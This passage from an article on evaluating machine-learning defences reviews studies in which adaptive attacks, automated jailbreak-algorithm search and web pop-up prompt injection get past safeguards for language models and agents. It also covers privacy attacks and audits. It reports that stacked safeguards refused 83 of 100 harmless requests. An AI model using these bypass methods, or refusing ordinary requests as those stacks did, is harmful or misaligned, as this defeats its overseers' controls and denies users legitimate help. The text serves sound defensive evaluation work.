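| Re-evaluation | Defences | Earlier result | Result after adapting the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors of adversarial images | One caught 98.5% of attacks | Attacks evaded all ten; that one caught none |
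| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 image defences | 80% robust accuracy for one | Six failed completely and one partly; 30% for the same one |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 image defences | 50% and 57% robust accuracy for two | All 13 did worse than claimed; 0.16% and under 5% for the same two |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 defences for agents | 12% of attacked tasks succeeded against one | Over 50% against every defence |
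| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 defences for language models | Near 0% attack success for most | Over 90% for most |

Carlini co-wrote four of these five studies, so they are not fully independent. But Zhan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion separately, as did Croce and Hein when they ran AutoAttack on 49 image models. The two language-model studies used different tasks and attacks for different defences, so the table can't show which defence is best.

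A tester who wants to know how much a defence helps should run an equally strong attack on the undefended model as a control. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, one agent with no defence obeyed 9% of the original injected instructions. After adaptation, attacks succeeded over half the time even with a defence in place. Part of this increase must come from the adapted attacks being stronger in general.

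Language-model defences have failed in similar ways. Three of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on training a model on collections of known attacks. One of these three let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but 96% of attacks adapted to the defence. Its model had learned to resist the attacks in its training data, as the models with thermometer encoding had. Nasr and colleagues say that only adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacks on the current model, as Mądry and colleagues' method does, has given meaningful robustness. Even then, they say, the model is robust only to the kinds of attack used in training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this kind of training also scales poorly to large models.

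Another defence ran an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute, and raised an alarm if both runs took the same action. The idea is that an action that doesn't depend on the user's request probably comes from an injected instruction. An automated search that was given no information about this check succeeded in 76% of cases, because it happened to find text that worked only in the real run. When it was given full details of the defence, it succeeded in 95%. None of the 12 defences works by isolating the agent's decisions from untrusted text, so these results don't cover that approach.

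People found successful attacks in every scenario they tried. On a subset where both methods were tested, people succeeded in all cases and the automated search in 69%. The comparison favours the people because it pools the efforts of a large group, but it still shows that a failed automated search is weak evidence that no better attack exists. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers who can't organise a competition spend some time attacking the defence by hand and make it easy for others to do so.

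Evidence on other kinds of defence is less complete. Nasr and colleagues list re-evaluations of defences against backdoors, other kinds of poisoning and membership inference, including Aerni and colleagues' re-evaluation of privacy defences. The list includes no re-evaluations of defences against model extraction, though Nasr and colleagues don't present it as complete. A hospital that buys such a defence should assume that nobody has tested it with an adaptive attack until it sees results from such a test. The same four steps apply to testing these defences. For example, if a defence checks for unusual queries, the tester can add a term to the attack's objective that keeps queries close to ordinary X-rays.

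### How much of this work programs can do

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could construct such attacks. An agent receives the paper and code for an image defence and must produce adversarial examples that defeat it. A program can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy.

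The benchmark includes 24 defences rewritten as exercises for students and 51 implementations from real research code. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Memorised attacks probably don't explain these successes. Some of the defences had published attacks that an agent might have seen in training, but giving the agents the attack paper didn't help much. Much of the difficulty seems to come from working with messy code, which human testers also have to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so later agents can probably do better.

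*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write attack algorithms rather than individual attacks. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 existing algorithms and a program that scored new ones using a fixed amount of computing power. The agent repeatedly proposed an algorithm, tested it and checked its score. Against a model that filters harmful requests, the best new algorithm got past the filter 80% of the time on 40 requests that the agent hadn't seen during development, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, even though the agent had developed it on other models. The best earlier automated method succeeded on 82%.

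Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods. When an agent started with only one older algorithm, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. All these attacks required access to the target's parameters, and success against the second target meant only that the model printed a particular word.

The researchers argue that this kind of automated search should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. That seems reasonable for the last step, where an agent can try more variations than a person has time for. It is less clear that agents can handle the first two steps. The agents were improving a general search method, whereas the attack on the noise-based detector began when somebody noticed that its score was the sum of two terms. A developer who relies on automated search alone could miss an attack like that.

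### Whether such attackers are realistic

A defence can fail even if, as designers sometimes object, nobody outside a laboratory has the model's parameters, the computing power and complete knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors they tested were much less effective than reported against a strong standard attack, even though the attacker didn't know that a detector existed.

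*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker with modest resources. The attacker controls a pop-up on a web page and tries to make an agent sign in, grant a permission or download a file. The attacker knows how the defence works but has no access to parameters or gradients, and can revise the pop-up over at most ten rounds. On average, the attacks reached their final goal about 92% of the time, both for agents that see only screenshots (with ten defences) and for agents that also read the page's code (with eleven).

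After each round, this attacker sees how the agent responded and, for some defences, why the defence raised an alarm. The owner of a malicious website would rarely see this when a stranger's agent visits. But if the agent and its defence are on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. Zhang and colleagues also found that pages that succeeded against one agent worked on others without further changes.

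The objection is stronger when the defender can enforce a limit. The invented hospital can count queries and cut off a customer after 100,000, so it can fairly assume that limit in its claim, but it can't control how long an attacker's computer runs. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence doesn't become more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but only when that amount is beyond anything current technology can provide, so a few days on rented processors isn't enough.

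### Whether several weak defences make a strong one

If one filter misses a fifth of attacks, two such filters might miss only $0.2\times0.2=4\%$. This calculation assumes that they fail independently. If two layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, and their failures have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With $\rho=0.6$, the two filters would together miss 13.6% of attacks. Even this figure applies only to a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that get past both filters.

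Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the effect on Vicuna-7B, a small open language model with weak safety training. The tests used 100 harmful requests and seven safeguards: two filters that look for odd text, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a guard model that checks requests and replies, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that takes a vote over slightly garbled copies of the request. The main attack evolved prompts over many generations, taking into account the safeguards in place. Without any safeguard, it obtained a harmful answer in 74% of attempts.

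They first attacked each safeguard separately and counted the requests on which every one failed, which gives a prediction for the whole stack. Then they attacked the stack itself:

| Safeguards | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Attack success against the best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
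| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

The predictions for the pairs were too optimistic, and randomness in the attack can explain most of the error. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly attacked the undefended model, the results of two runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests would both succeed on about 67%. Someone who tested two useless safeguards separately would therefore predict that together they reduce attack success from 74% to 67%. To avoid this error, a tester has to attack the assembled system.

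Layering six weak safeguards worked better than using the best of them alone, but the guard model provided nearly all the protection in the full stack. A second attack used another language model that rewrote its own prompts. It got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who had run only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard model's strength.

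The stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8 for the undefended model. Of those 83 requests, 23 had passed every safeguard when each was tested alone, so separate testing also underestimated how often the stack would refuse harmless requests. The stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because these requests were unusually likely to cause them. Even so, much of the stack's apparent security came from refusing almost anything that looked suspicious.

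Vicuna-7B is far weaker than current commercial models, so the percentages won't apply to them. In a repeat on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily, six safeguards without the guard model let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

Nasr and colleagues got their attacks past several detectors used together, but they still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because detectors stop some careless attackers. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, one text filter blocked every request containing a ready-made attack string but none of the 100 prompts that the evolving attack wrote in fluent English.

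## Choosing measures, controls and baselines

A defence can look good or bad against the same attack, depending on how the tester counts the attack's successes. The invented hospital claims that no attacker can identify more than 1% of its 50,000 training X-rays, so an attacker could identify 500 patients without contradicting the claim. The hospital's test would give the same result whether every patient had a 1% chance of exposure or an attacker was certain to identify 500 particular patients and nobody else.

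### One exposed person in a good average

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate the problem with an absurd defence that they call "name and shame". It picks one person's record and publishes a single number, which is 1 if the record is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. This exposes that person completely and reveals nothing about anyone else. If a tester runs a membership attack on a collection $D$ of members and non-members, the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) satisfy

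$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\mathrm{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}.$$

With the hospital's 50,000 training X-rays and 50,000 others, the last term is 0.001%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would find at most 0.101% of members, so the defence would easily pass the hospital's test. Adding more records would make the defence look even better without making the exposed person any safer.

Real models show a milder form of this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 images, and attacked them with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. They measured the attack's true positive rate for each image separately, with a threshold that kept that image's false positive rate to at most 0.1%. The true positive rate was 99.9% for the most exposed image, compared with 4% under the usual calculation, which pools all the images.

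Many of the most exposed images had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck". Others were ambiguous, such as a bird on a car, or unusual, such as a boat on land. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) had already proposed estimating each record's probability of being in the training set, and found that the risk varied widely between records.

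### Canaries instead of 20,000 models

Measuring the risk to a single record takes thousands of models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 models trained without the record should produce only one false positive. Aerni and colleagues needed fewer models because they spread the test over 500 canaries, which are records that a tester inserts to measure leakage. They trained 64 models on the same 49,500 other images and added each canary to the training data of a random half of the models. They then used each model in turn as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gave 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries that the target had not trained on, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponded to 16 false positives.

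The result depends on the choice of canaries. With 500 random images, the attack would again find only about 4% of members. With the 500 most exposed images, it finds 63%, compared with 99.9% for the single most exposed image, because the risk falls quickly after the first few. Finding the most exposed images also takes thousands of models. Images with randomly chosen wrong labels came close to 99.9%.

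Canaries must also not help the model learn one another. If a tester added hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and could then fit each picture with less memorisation. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they contain no pattern for the model to learn.

At eight hours per run, the hypothetical hospital could train 64 models in about three weeks on one graphics processor. It would use these models only for testing, since nobody should train a diagnostic tool on wrong diagnoses. It could then make a claim about individuals, for example that no attacker can detect any given training X-ray more than 5% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Tests with the canaries can refute this claim but can't prove it, because some real patient may be more exposed than any canary.

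### Five defences and a stronger baseline

Aerni and colleagues then re-tested five defences:

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too low.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model on their predictions, using for each image only the models that didn't train on it.
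- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic images, which a model trained on the real data has labelled.
- Self-supervised learning first learns to describe images without using their labels. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

They adapted the attack or the canaries to each defence. HAMP outputs random probabilities, so they checked only whether it correctly labelled 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image. Wrong labels hardly affect self-supervised learning, so for that defence they used pictures from another collection as canaries and compared the model's internal representations of altered copies of the same picture.

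Aerni and colleagues compared five privacy defences with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence on the model and adds noise. Researchers usually add enough noise to obtain a meaningful guarantee of differential privacy, which makes the model much less accurate. None of the defences' original evaluations had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues used recent improvements to DP-SGD and reduced the noise until its accuracy was comparable to that of the defences, although this made the mathematical guarantee too weak to be meaningful.

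| Defence | Accuracy | Members found among ordinary images | Members found among canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
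| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

All the attack figures are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacks on SimCLR and MoCo in the last column needed access to part of the model's internals, while the other attacks needed only its outputs.

Data-free distillation looked like the most private of the five defences when tested on ordinary images, but it was the second-worst on canaries. Both tests used the LiRA attack, so the difference comes entirely from which records the tester measured. Some earlier researchers argued that the method was private because its synthetic images didn't look like the training images.

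SELENA is weak when the training set contains pairs of similar images. Suppose a picture of a bird is labelled "airplane" and a nearly identical picture has the right label. SELENA labels the second picture using models that didn't train on it, but some of them trained on the first and pass on its wrong label. The attack found 13.8% of mislabelled canaries without duplicates and 52.7% with them. The second figure is close to 50% because each duplicate was in only half the training sets. When every training set contained the duplicates, the attack found 99.7%.

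In Aerni and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the only dataset they used, DP-SGD was clearly better than the defences with about 88% accuracy. The comparison is less clear for the two most accurate defences, because SELENA was more accurate than any of the DP-SGD models, and DP-SGD leaked badly when they raised its accuracy to 91.8%. The results still show that a new defence should be compared with a well-tuned competitor at the same accuracy, because almost any method looks good compared with one that has lost too much accuracy to be useful.

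A baseline can also be as simple as stopping ordinary training early. Song and Mittal re-tested two defences whose designers had reported attack accuracy between 50.1% and 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Better attacks reached between 58.6% and 74.2%. One of the defences, which trains a model to fool a simulated attacker, protected privacy no better than early stopping.

Damien Desfontaines, in the blog post *Paper highlight*, blames such results on incentives. Looking for a stronger attack or tuning a competing method takes extra work and can only make a researcher's own defence look less impressive and harder to publish. He suspects companies selling privacy products have the same incentives. A hospital buying a defence should therefore ask who tested it and what they compared it with.

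### Averages over different tasks

Robust accuracy is also an average. If 20% of the invented hospital's test X-rays show pneumonia, a classifier could reach the promised 80% even if an attacker hid every case of pneumonia. The hospital should report robust accuracy separately for each diagnosis.

A similar problem affects tests of language-model agents. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran 945 simulated contests in 21 scenarios, with one language model attacking and another defending. Attacks succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two rates.

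Results differ greatly between tasks, so the overall ranking is of very little use for choosing a model to guard passwords. In a scenario where the defender had to keep a password secret, attacks succeeded in 9 of 15 contests against Opus and in 1 of 15 against each of the others. When Jain and colleagues repeated this scenario with 60 contests per defender, attacks succeeded 30 times against Opus, 6 times against GPT-5.4 and 3 times against Gemini. In another scenario, the attacker tried to get a scientific paper accepted by forging authority, for example with a fake update to a reviewer's score. In 60 contests per defender, this worked 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus.

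### Repeated attempts and small samples

An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Attempts on the same target may not be independent. Suppose an attack has a 1% success rate against two agents. The first agent has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the task, so 100 attempts per task would defeat it on about 63% of tasks. The second always fails on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, so 100 attempts per task would still defeat it on only 1% of tasks. A tester who makes one attempt per task can't tell the two agents apart. The tester should repeat the attack on each task and report both the success rate per attempt and the share of tasks on which any attempt succeeds.

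A test with no successes is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the true success rate is $p$, all $n$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, at least one of another 100 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. A developer who wants to claim a success rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 failed attempts.

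In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, the attacker had up to 15 rounds. It saw the defender's earlier replies and whether each attempt had worked, while the defender started afresh each round. Had the contests stopped after the first round, the attack success rates against the three defenders would have been 0%, 0% and 1%, instead of 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. The rates were still rising at the fifteenth round. The benchmark's conference abstract gives slightly different final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, which is another reason not to rank models on small differences.

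The attackers did better over time partly because they learned from their failures. In three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't won none, although both had 15 attempts. In a separate experiment, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests against defenders that forgot earlier rounds and in 31% against defenders that remembered them. A tester should therefore report what each side remembers between attempts.

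Attacks saved from earlier tests are a poor substitute for new ones. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the same model, but only 12% worked on a different one. A developer who tests a new model with attacks that succeeded against older ones could easily mistake this poor transfer for robustness.

### Measuring attacks by computation

Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes, which can range from filling in a template to running the target model more than a hundred times. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead. It plots the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used per request, with one point for each number of attempts. It also reports how much computation the attack needs to succeed on half of the requests.

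One of their targets was Tülu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Each attack had at most ten attempts per request:

| Attack on the final version of Tülu 3 | Requests on which it succeeded | Trillions of operations to succeed on half |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 54% | 504 |
| Another language model rewrites the prompt | 79% | 72 |
| Ready-made templates | 90% | 26 |

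The attack that needed the fewest resources was also the most successful, so anyone who tested only the gradient-based search would have overestimated both the model's resistance and the resources needed to break it.

The gradient-based search needed about 20 times as much computation against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. But the larger model, with 14 times as many parameters, takes about 14 times as much computation to run, so most of the increase comes from the computation per attempt and not from needing more attempts. The totals also include the computation used by the language model that judges each reply. This judge accounts for nearly all the computation in a template attack on the smallest model, according to the formula Ehghaghi and colleagues use.

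They argue that a defender can deter attackers by making attacks expensive, but none of the costs they measured would deter anyone. Their gradient-based runs took between 3 and 10 hours for 200 requests on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. Measuring cost this way is useful for comparing attacks, but it leaves out skilled labour.

### Checking that the attack needs the model

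A membership attack is supposed to learn something from the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this by trying to separate members from non-members without using the model at all. They did so on eight collections that researchers had used to test membership inference on large models, and beat the best published attack on every one. These are five of their results:

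| Collection | False-positive rate | Members found by the best published attack | Members found without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier months against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

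The members of the Wikipedia collection came from pages about events before 2017, and the non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues found 52.3% of members just by checking whether every date in the text was earlier than 2023. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in the text did better.

Even when the dates match, members and non-members can differ in other ways. The Gutenberg books all came from the same period, but Project Gutenberg had added the non-members to its website later, after changing the format of its introductory text. Links in the older files ended in ".htm" and links in the newer ones in ".html". In the collection of captions, a program had translated the non-members into English. It rarely produced stray Russian letters, so these were much more common among members.

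The comparison was somewhat unfair to the published attacks, because Das and colleagues trained most of their classifiers on labelled examples of members and non-members. Some of the classifiers' margins over the attacks were also tiny. The attacks may still have detected some real leakage, but these collections can't show it, since a tester doesn't know how much of the result comes from dates and formatting.

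The best remedy is to set records aside at random before training. Suppose the invented hospital trained on X-rays from before 2022 and used newer ones as non-members. An attack might then tell the two groups apart by detecting a new scanner. If the hospital had instead set aside a random tenth of its X-rays, the groups would differ only by chance. A tester who has to use an existing collection should train a classifier to separate members from non-members without using the target model's output, and report its results next to the attack's.

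### Proving that a model trained on someone's data

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a language model on her book might offer the result of a membership inference attack as evidence in court. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that this wouldn't prove her claim, because she would also have to show that the attack rarely flags models that were not trained on her book. She can't measure how often that happens without the company's data and computing resources.

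Testing the attack on other books doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the attack flags a book as training data whenever the model's loss on it is below 0.5, and the company's model has a loss of 1 on every other book it wasn't trained on. The attack then produces no false positives on those books. But her book may be unusual, so that half of all models trained without it would still have a loss of 0 on it. The false-positive rate would then be 50% for her book, despite being 0% for the others.

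An author who wants to show that a model trained on her book might compare the probabilities it assigns to the published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because publication led other people to write about him and the model would have trained on some of that writing.

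They describe three kinds of evidence that would be convincing:

- **A random canary.** Before publishing a page, the owner adds a random nine-digit number where only a program is likely to read it. Later, the owner ranks all possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model didn't train on the page, the true number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it is among the $k$ lowest of $N$ numbers is then at most $k/N$. With a billion possible numbers, a place among the lowest ten million gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%.
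- **A watermark.** A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the owner publishes text that uses words from one list slightly more often. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference. Because the key is random, the owner can calculate how likely such a preference would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it.
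- **A recited passage.** The owner gets the model to produce a long, unusual passage from a short prompt. If the owner tries $P$ prompts and there are $U$ equally likely continuations, the false-positive rate is roughly $P/U$ at most. Real continuations aren't equally likely, so this explains why the passage should be long and unusual but doesn't give an exact probability.

Canaries and watermarks must be added before publication, so they can't help with a book that is already on sale. A passage that the model recites can help, but it doesn't show where the company got the text. The model may have trained on a pirated copy or on long quotations in reviews.

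These objections don't apply to the invented hospital's own tests, because the hospital knows its training data and can train models without any given X-ray. But a patient who suspects that the hospital used an X-ray without permission has the same problem as the novelist.

### Errors by judges

Suppose a language model that judges jailbreaks recognises a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is $a$, the measured rate is

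$$m=sa+f(1-a),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad a=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s=90\%$ and $f=5\%$, a true rate of 5% appears as 9.25%. To correct the measured rate, the tester can estimate $s$ and $f$ by asking people to label a random sample of replies. The sample should come from the same attack, since $s$ and $f$ can differ between attacks.

False alarms inflate the measured success rate more when each request is attempted repeatedly. Ehghaghi and colleagues had a small language model judge every reply, and counted a request as a success as soon as the judge flagged one. Suppose such a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. With ten attempts per request, the measured success rate would be 18% even against a model that never gives a harmful reply. Missed successes matter less in this design, because the attack continues and may succeed again. Human reviewers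 should therefore check the flagged replies first.

Fixed rules also produce errors. Jain and colleagues report that some of their automatic checks could miss a password that the defender wrote out while refusing to reveal it. Others could record a failure when the defender repaired the dangerous part of a piece of code and then approved it.

### False alarms and lost usefulness

Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. If a service receives 100 attacks and a million harmless requests a day, the filter blocks 90 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are attacks. The developer should measure false alarms on requests that resemble those of real users, and separately on harmless requests that look suspicious.

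Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted that task. Across six scenarios, the overall success rate of attacks fell from 41% to 26%. Attacks that relied on forged authority stopped working in two scenarios, but the paragraph made no difference to password theft. An agent with this instruction might also ignore a genuine correction from its user, so a test of the defence should include genuine corrections.

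The same project ran a competition in which 20 teams submitted defences. On ordinary tasks, the median team's system gave a helpful answer 96.6% of the time on the first attempt and 99.1% of the time within three, as rated by a language model. The first figure is closer to what users experience, since about one request in 30 would fail and have to be repeated. A developer who allows users several attempts but attackers only one makes the defence look both more useful and more secure.

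Average accuracy can also hide the harm a privacy defence does to accuracy on rare cases. Aerni and colleagues cite a proof by Feldman that, when data contains many rare kinds of example, a classifier has to memorise some of them to be as accurate as possible. A defence that prevents the hospital's classifier from memorising a patient with a rare implant may therefore make it worse at diagnosing the next patient who has one. Such patients hardly affect overall accuracy, so the hospital should measure accuracy on rare cases separately.

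## Comparing the result with what can be proved

A successful attack shows the least a risk can be, and a proof shows the most it can be. Suppose the invented hospital's best membership attack finds 0.6% of its training X-rays at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while a proof rules out anything above 5.5%. The best possible attack would find between 0.6% and 5.5%, so the hospital has neither proved nor refuted its claim of at most 1%. It can look for stronger attacks or try to prove a tighter upper limit. If an attack found 7%, the test, the proof or the training code would have to contain a mistake.

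### Differential privacy

To state exactly how differential privacy limits the effect of one record, let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ only in that record. Training involves random choices, so each set can produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $A$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A]+\delta.$$

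Here $\varepsilon$ measures the privacy loss, and $\delta$ is a small allowance, such as 0.00001, for rare outcomes that exceed it. Neither is related to the pixel changes that these letters stood for earlier.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $D$ contain a patient's X-ray and $D'$ lack it, and let $A$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

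$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

Swapping the two training sets and considering the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, $1-\mathrm{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\mathrm{TPR})+\delta$. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives both limits. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows the converse, that a procedure is differentially private if it keeps every possible attack within these limits. Measuring an attack's true- and false-positive rates therefore tests the same property that the proof establishes.

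At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring $\delta$, the limits are:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest share of members that any attack can find |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2.3 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The hospital could prove its privacy claim by training with $\varepsilon=2.3$. With $\varepsilon=8$ the proof would allow almost anything.

The proof provides guarantees that no test can establish. It covers the most exposed patient as well as the average one, and it holds even if the attacker knows or has planted every other training record and has unlimited computing power. It also covers anything people later do with the model, so a better attack or more queries can't exceed the limit.

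However, the guarantee applies to one record, and a patient may have several. If training guarantees $\varepsilon=1$ for each X-ray, a patient with five X-rays is guaranteed only $\varepsilon=5$, which allows an attack to detect that patient about 15% of the time instead of 0.27%.

### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD limits each record's influence as follows:

1. Put each record in the current batch with probability $q$, independently of the others.
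2. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length $c$, shrink it to that length. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma c$ to every number in the sum.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the noisy sum. Repeat for $\ell$ steps.

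Suppose $c=1$ and $\sigma=2$. An ordinary X-ray with a gradient of length 0.4 keeps it, while a mislabelled one with a gradient of length 30 has it cut to 1. Adding or removing any X-ray then moves the sum by at most half a standard deviation of the noise, so one step reveals little. Over thousands of steps the losses add up. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a simple way to calculate the total:

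$$v=\ell\,\ln\!\big(1+q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)\big)$$

If half the candidates are members, no attacker can be right more often than

$$\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{e^{v}-1}{e^{v}+3}}.$$

If the hospital trained for 10,000 steps with about 500 of its 50,000 X-rays in each batch, this limit would be 87% with $\sigma=1$ and 64% with $\sigma=2$.

The extra noise lowers accuracy. With $\varepsilon=8$, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by Steinke and colleagues classified 76% of test images correctly, which was close to the best result known for that $\varepsilon$. The undefended classifier in the comparison by Aerni and colleagues reached 94%. Despite this large loss of accuracy, the guarantee rules out almost nothing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. DP-SGD may still resist known attacks at such settings, as Aerni and colleagues found, but the evidence for that comes from tests rather than the guarantee.

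### Turning an attack into an audit

A privacy audit uses the limit on membership inference in reverse. An attack with known error rates shows that

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this to check a variant of DP-SGD whose designers claimed $\varepsilon=0.21$ and 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the usual digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had trained on that image if its loss on the image was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and 174 of those that hadn't.

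If $\varepsilon$ were 0.21, an attack with this false-positive rate should find at most about 0.22% of members, but this one found 4.9%. After allowing generously for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79. They had picked the image and threshold using other models, then discarded those models, so the choice couldn't inflate the result.

The proof was sound, but the code divided by the batch size one time too many, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Correcting the error made the model much less accurate. There is also a quick check for this mistake, which the faulty code failed. If the code assumes that one record can change the batch's gradient by at most $s$, a batch of $B$ records can't have a gradient longer than $Bs$.

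A thousand models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one processor. The invented hospital needs eight hours for a single model, so the same audit would take it 11 months. Steinke and colleagues devised an audit that needs only one training run:

1. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
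2. The auditor trains the model once and gives every canary a score, such as how far its loss fell during training.
3. The auditor guesses "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

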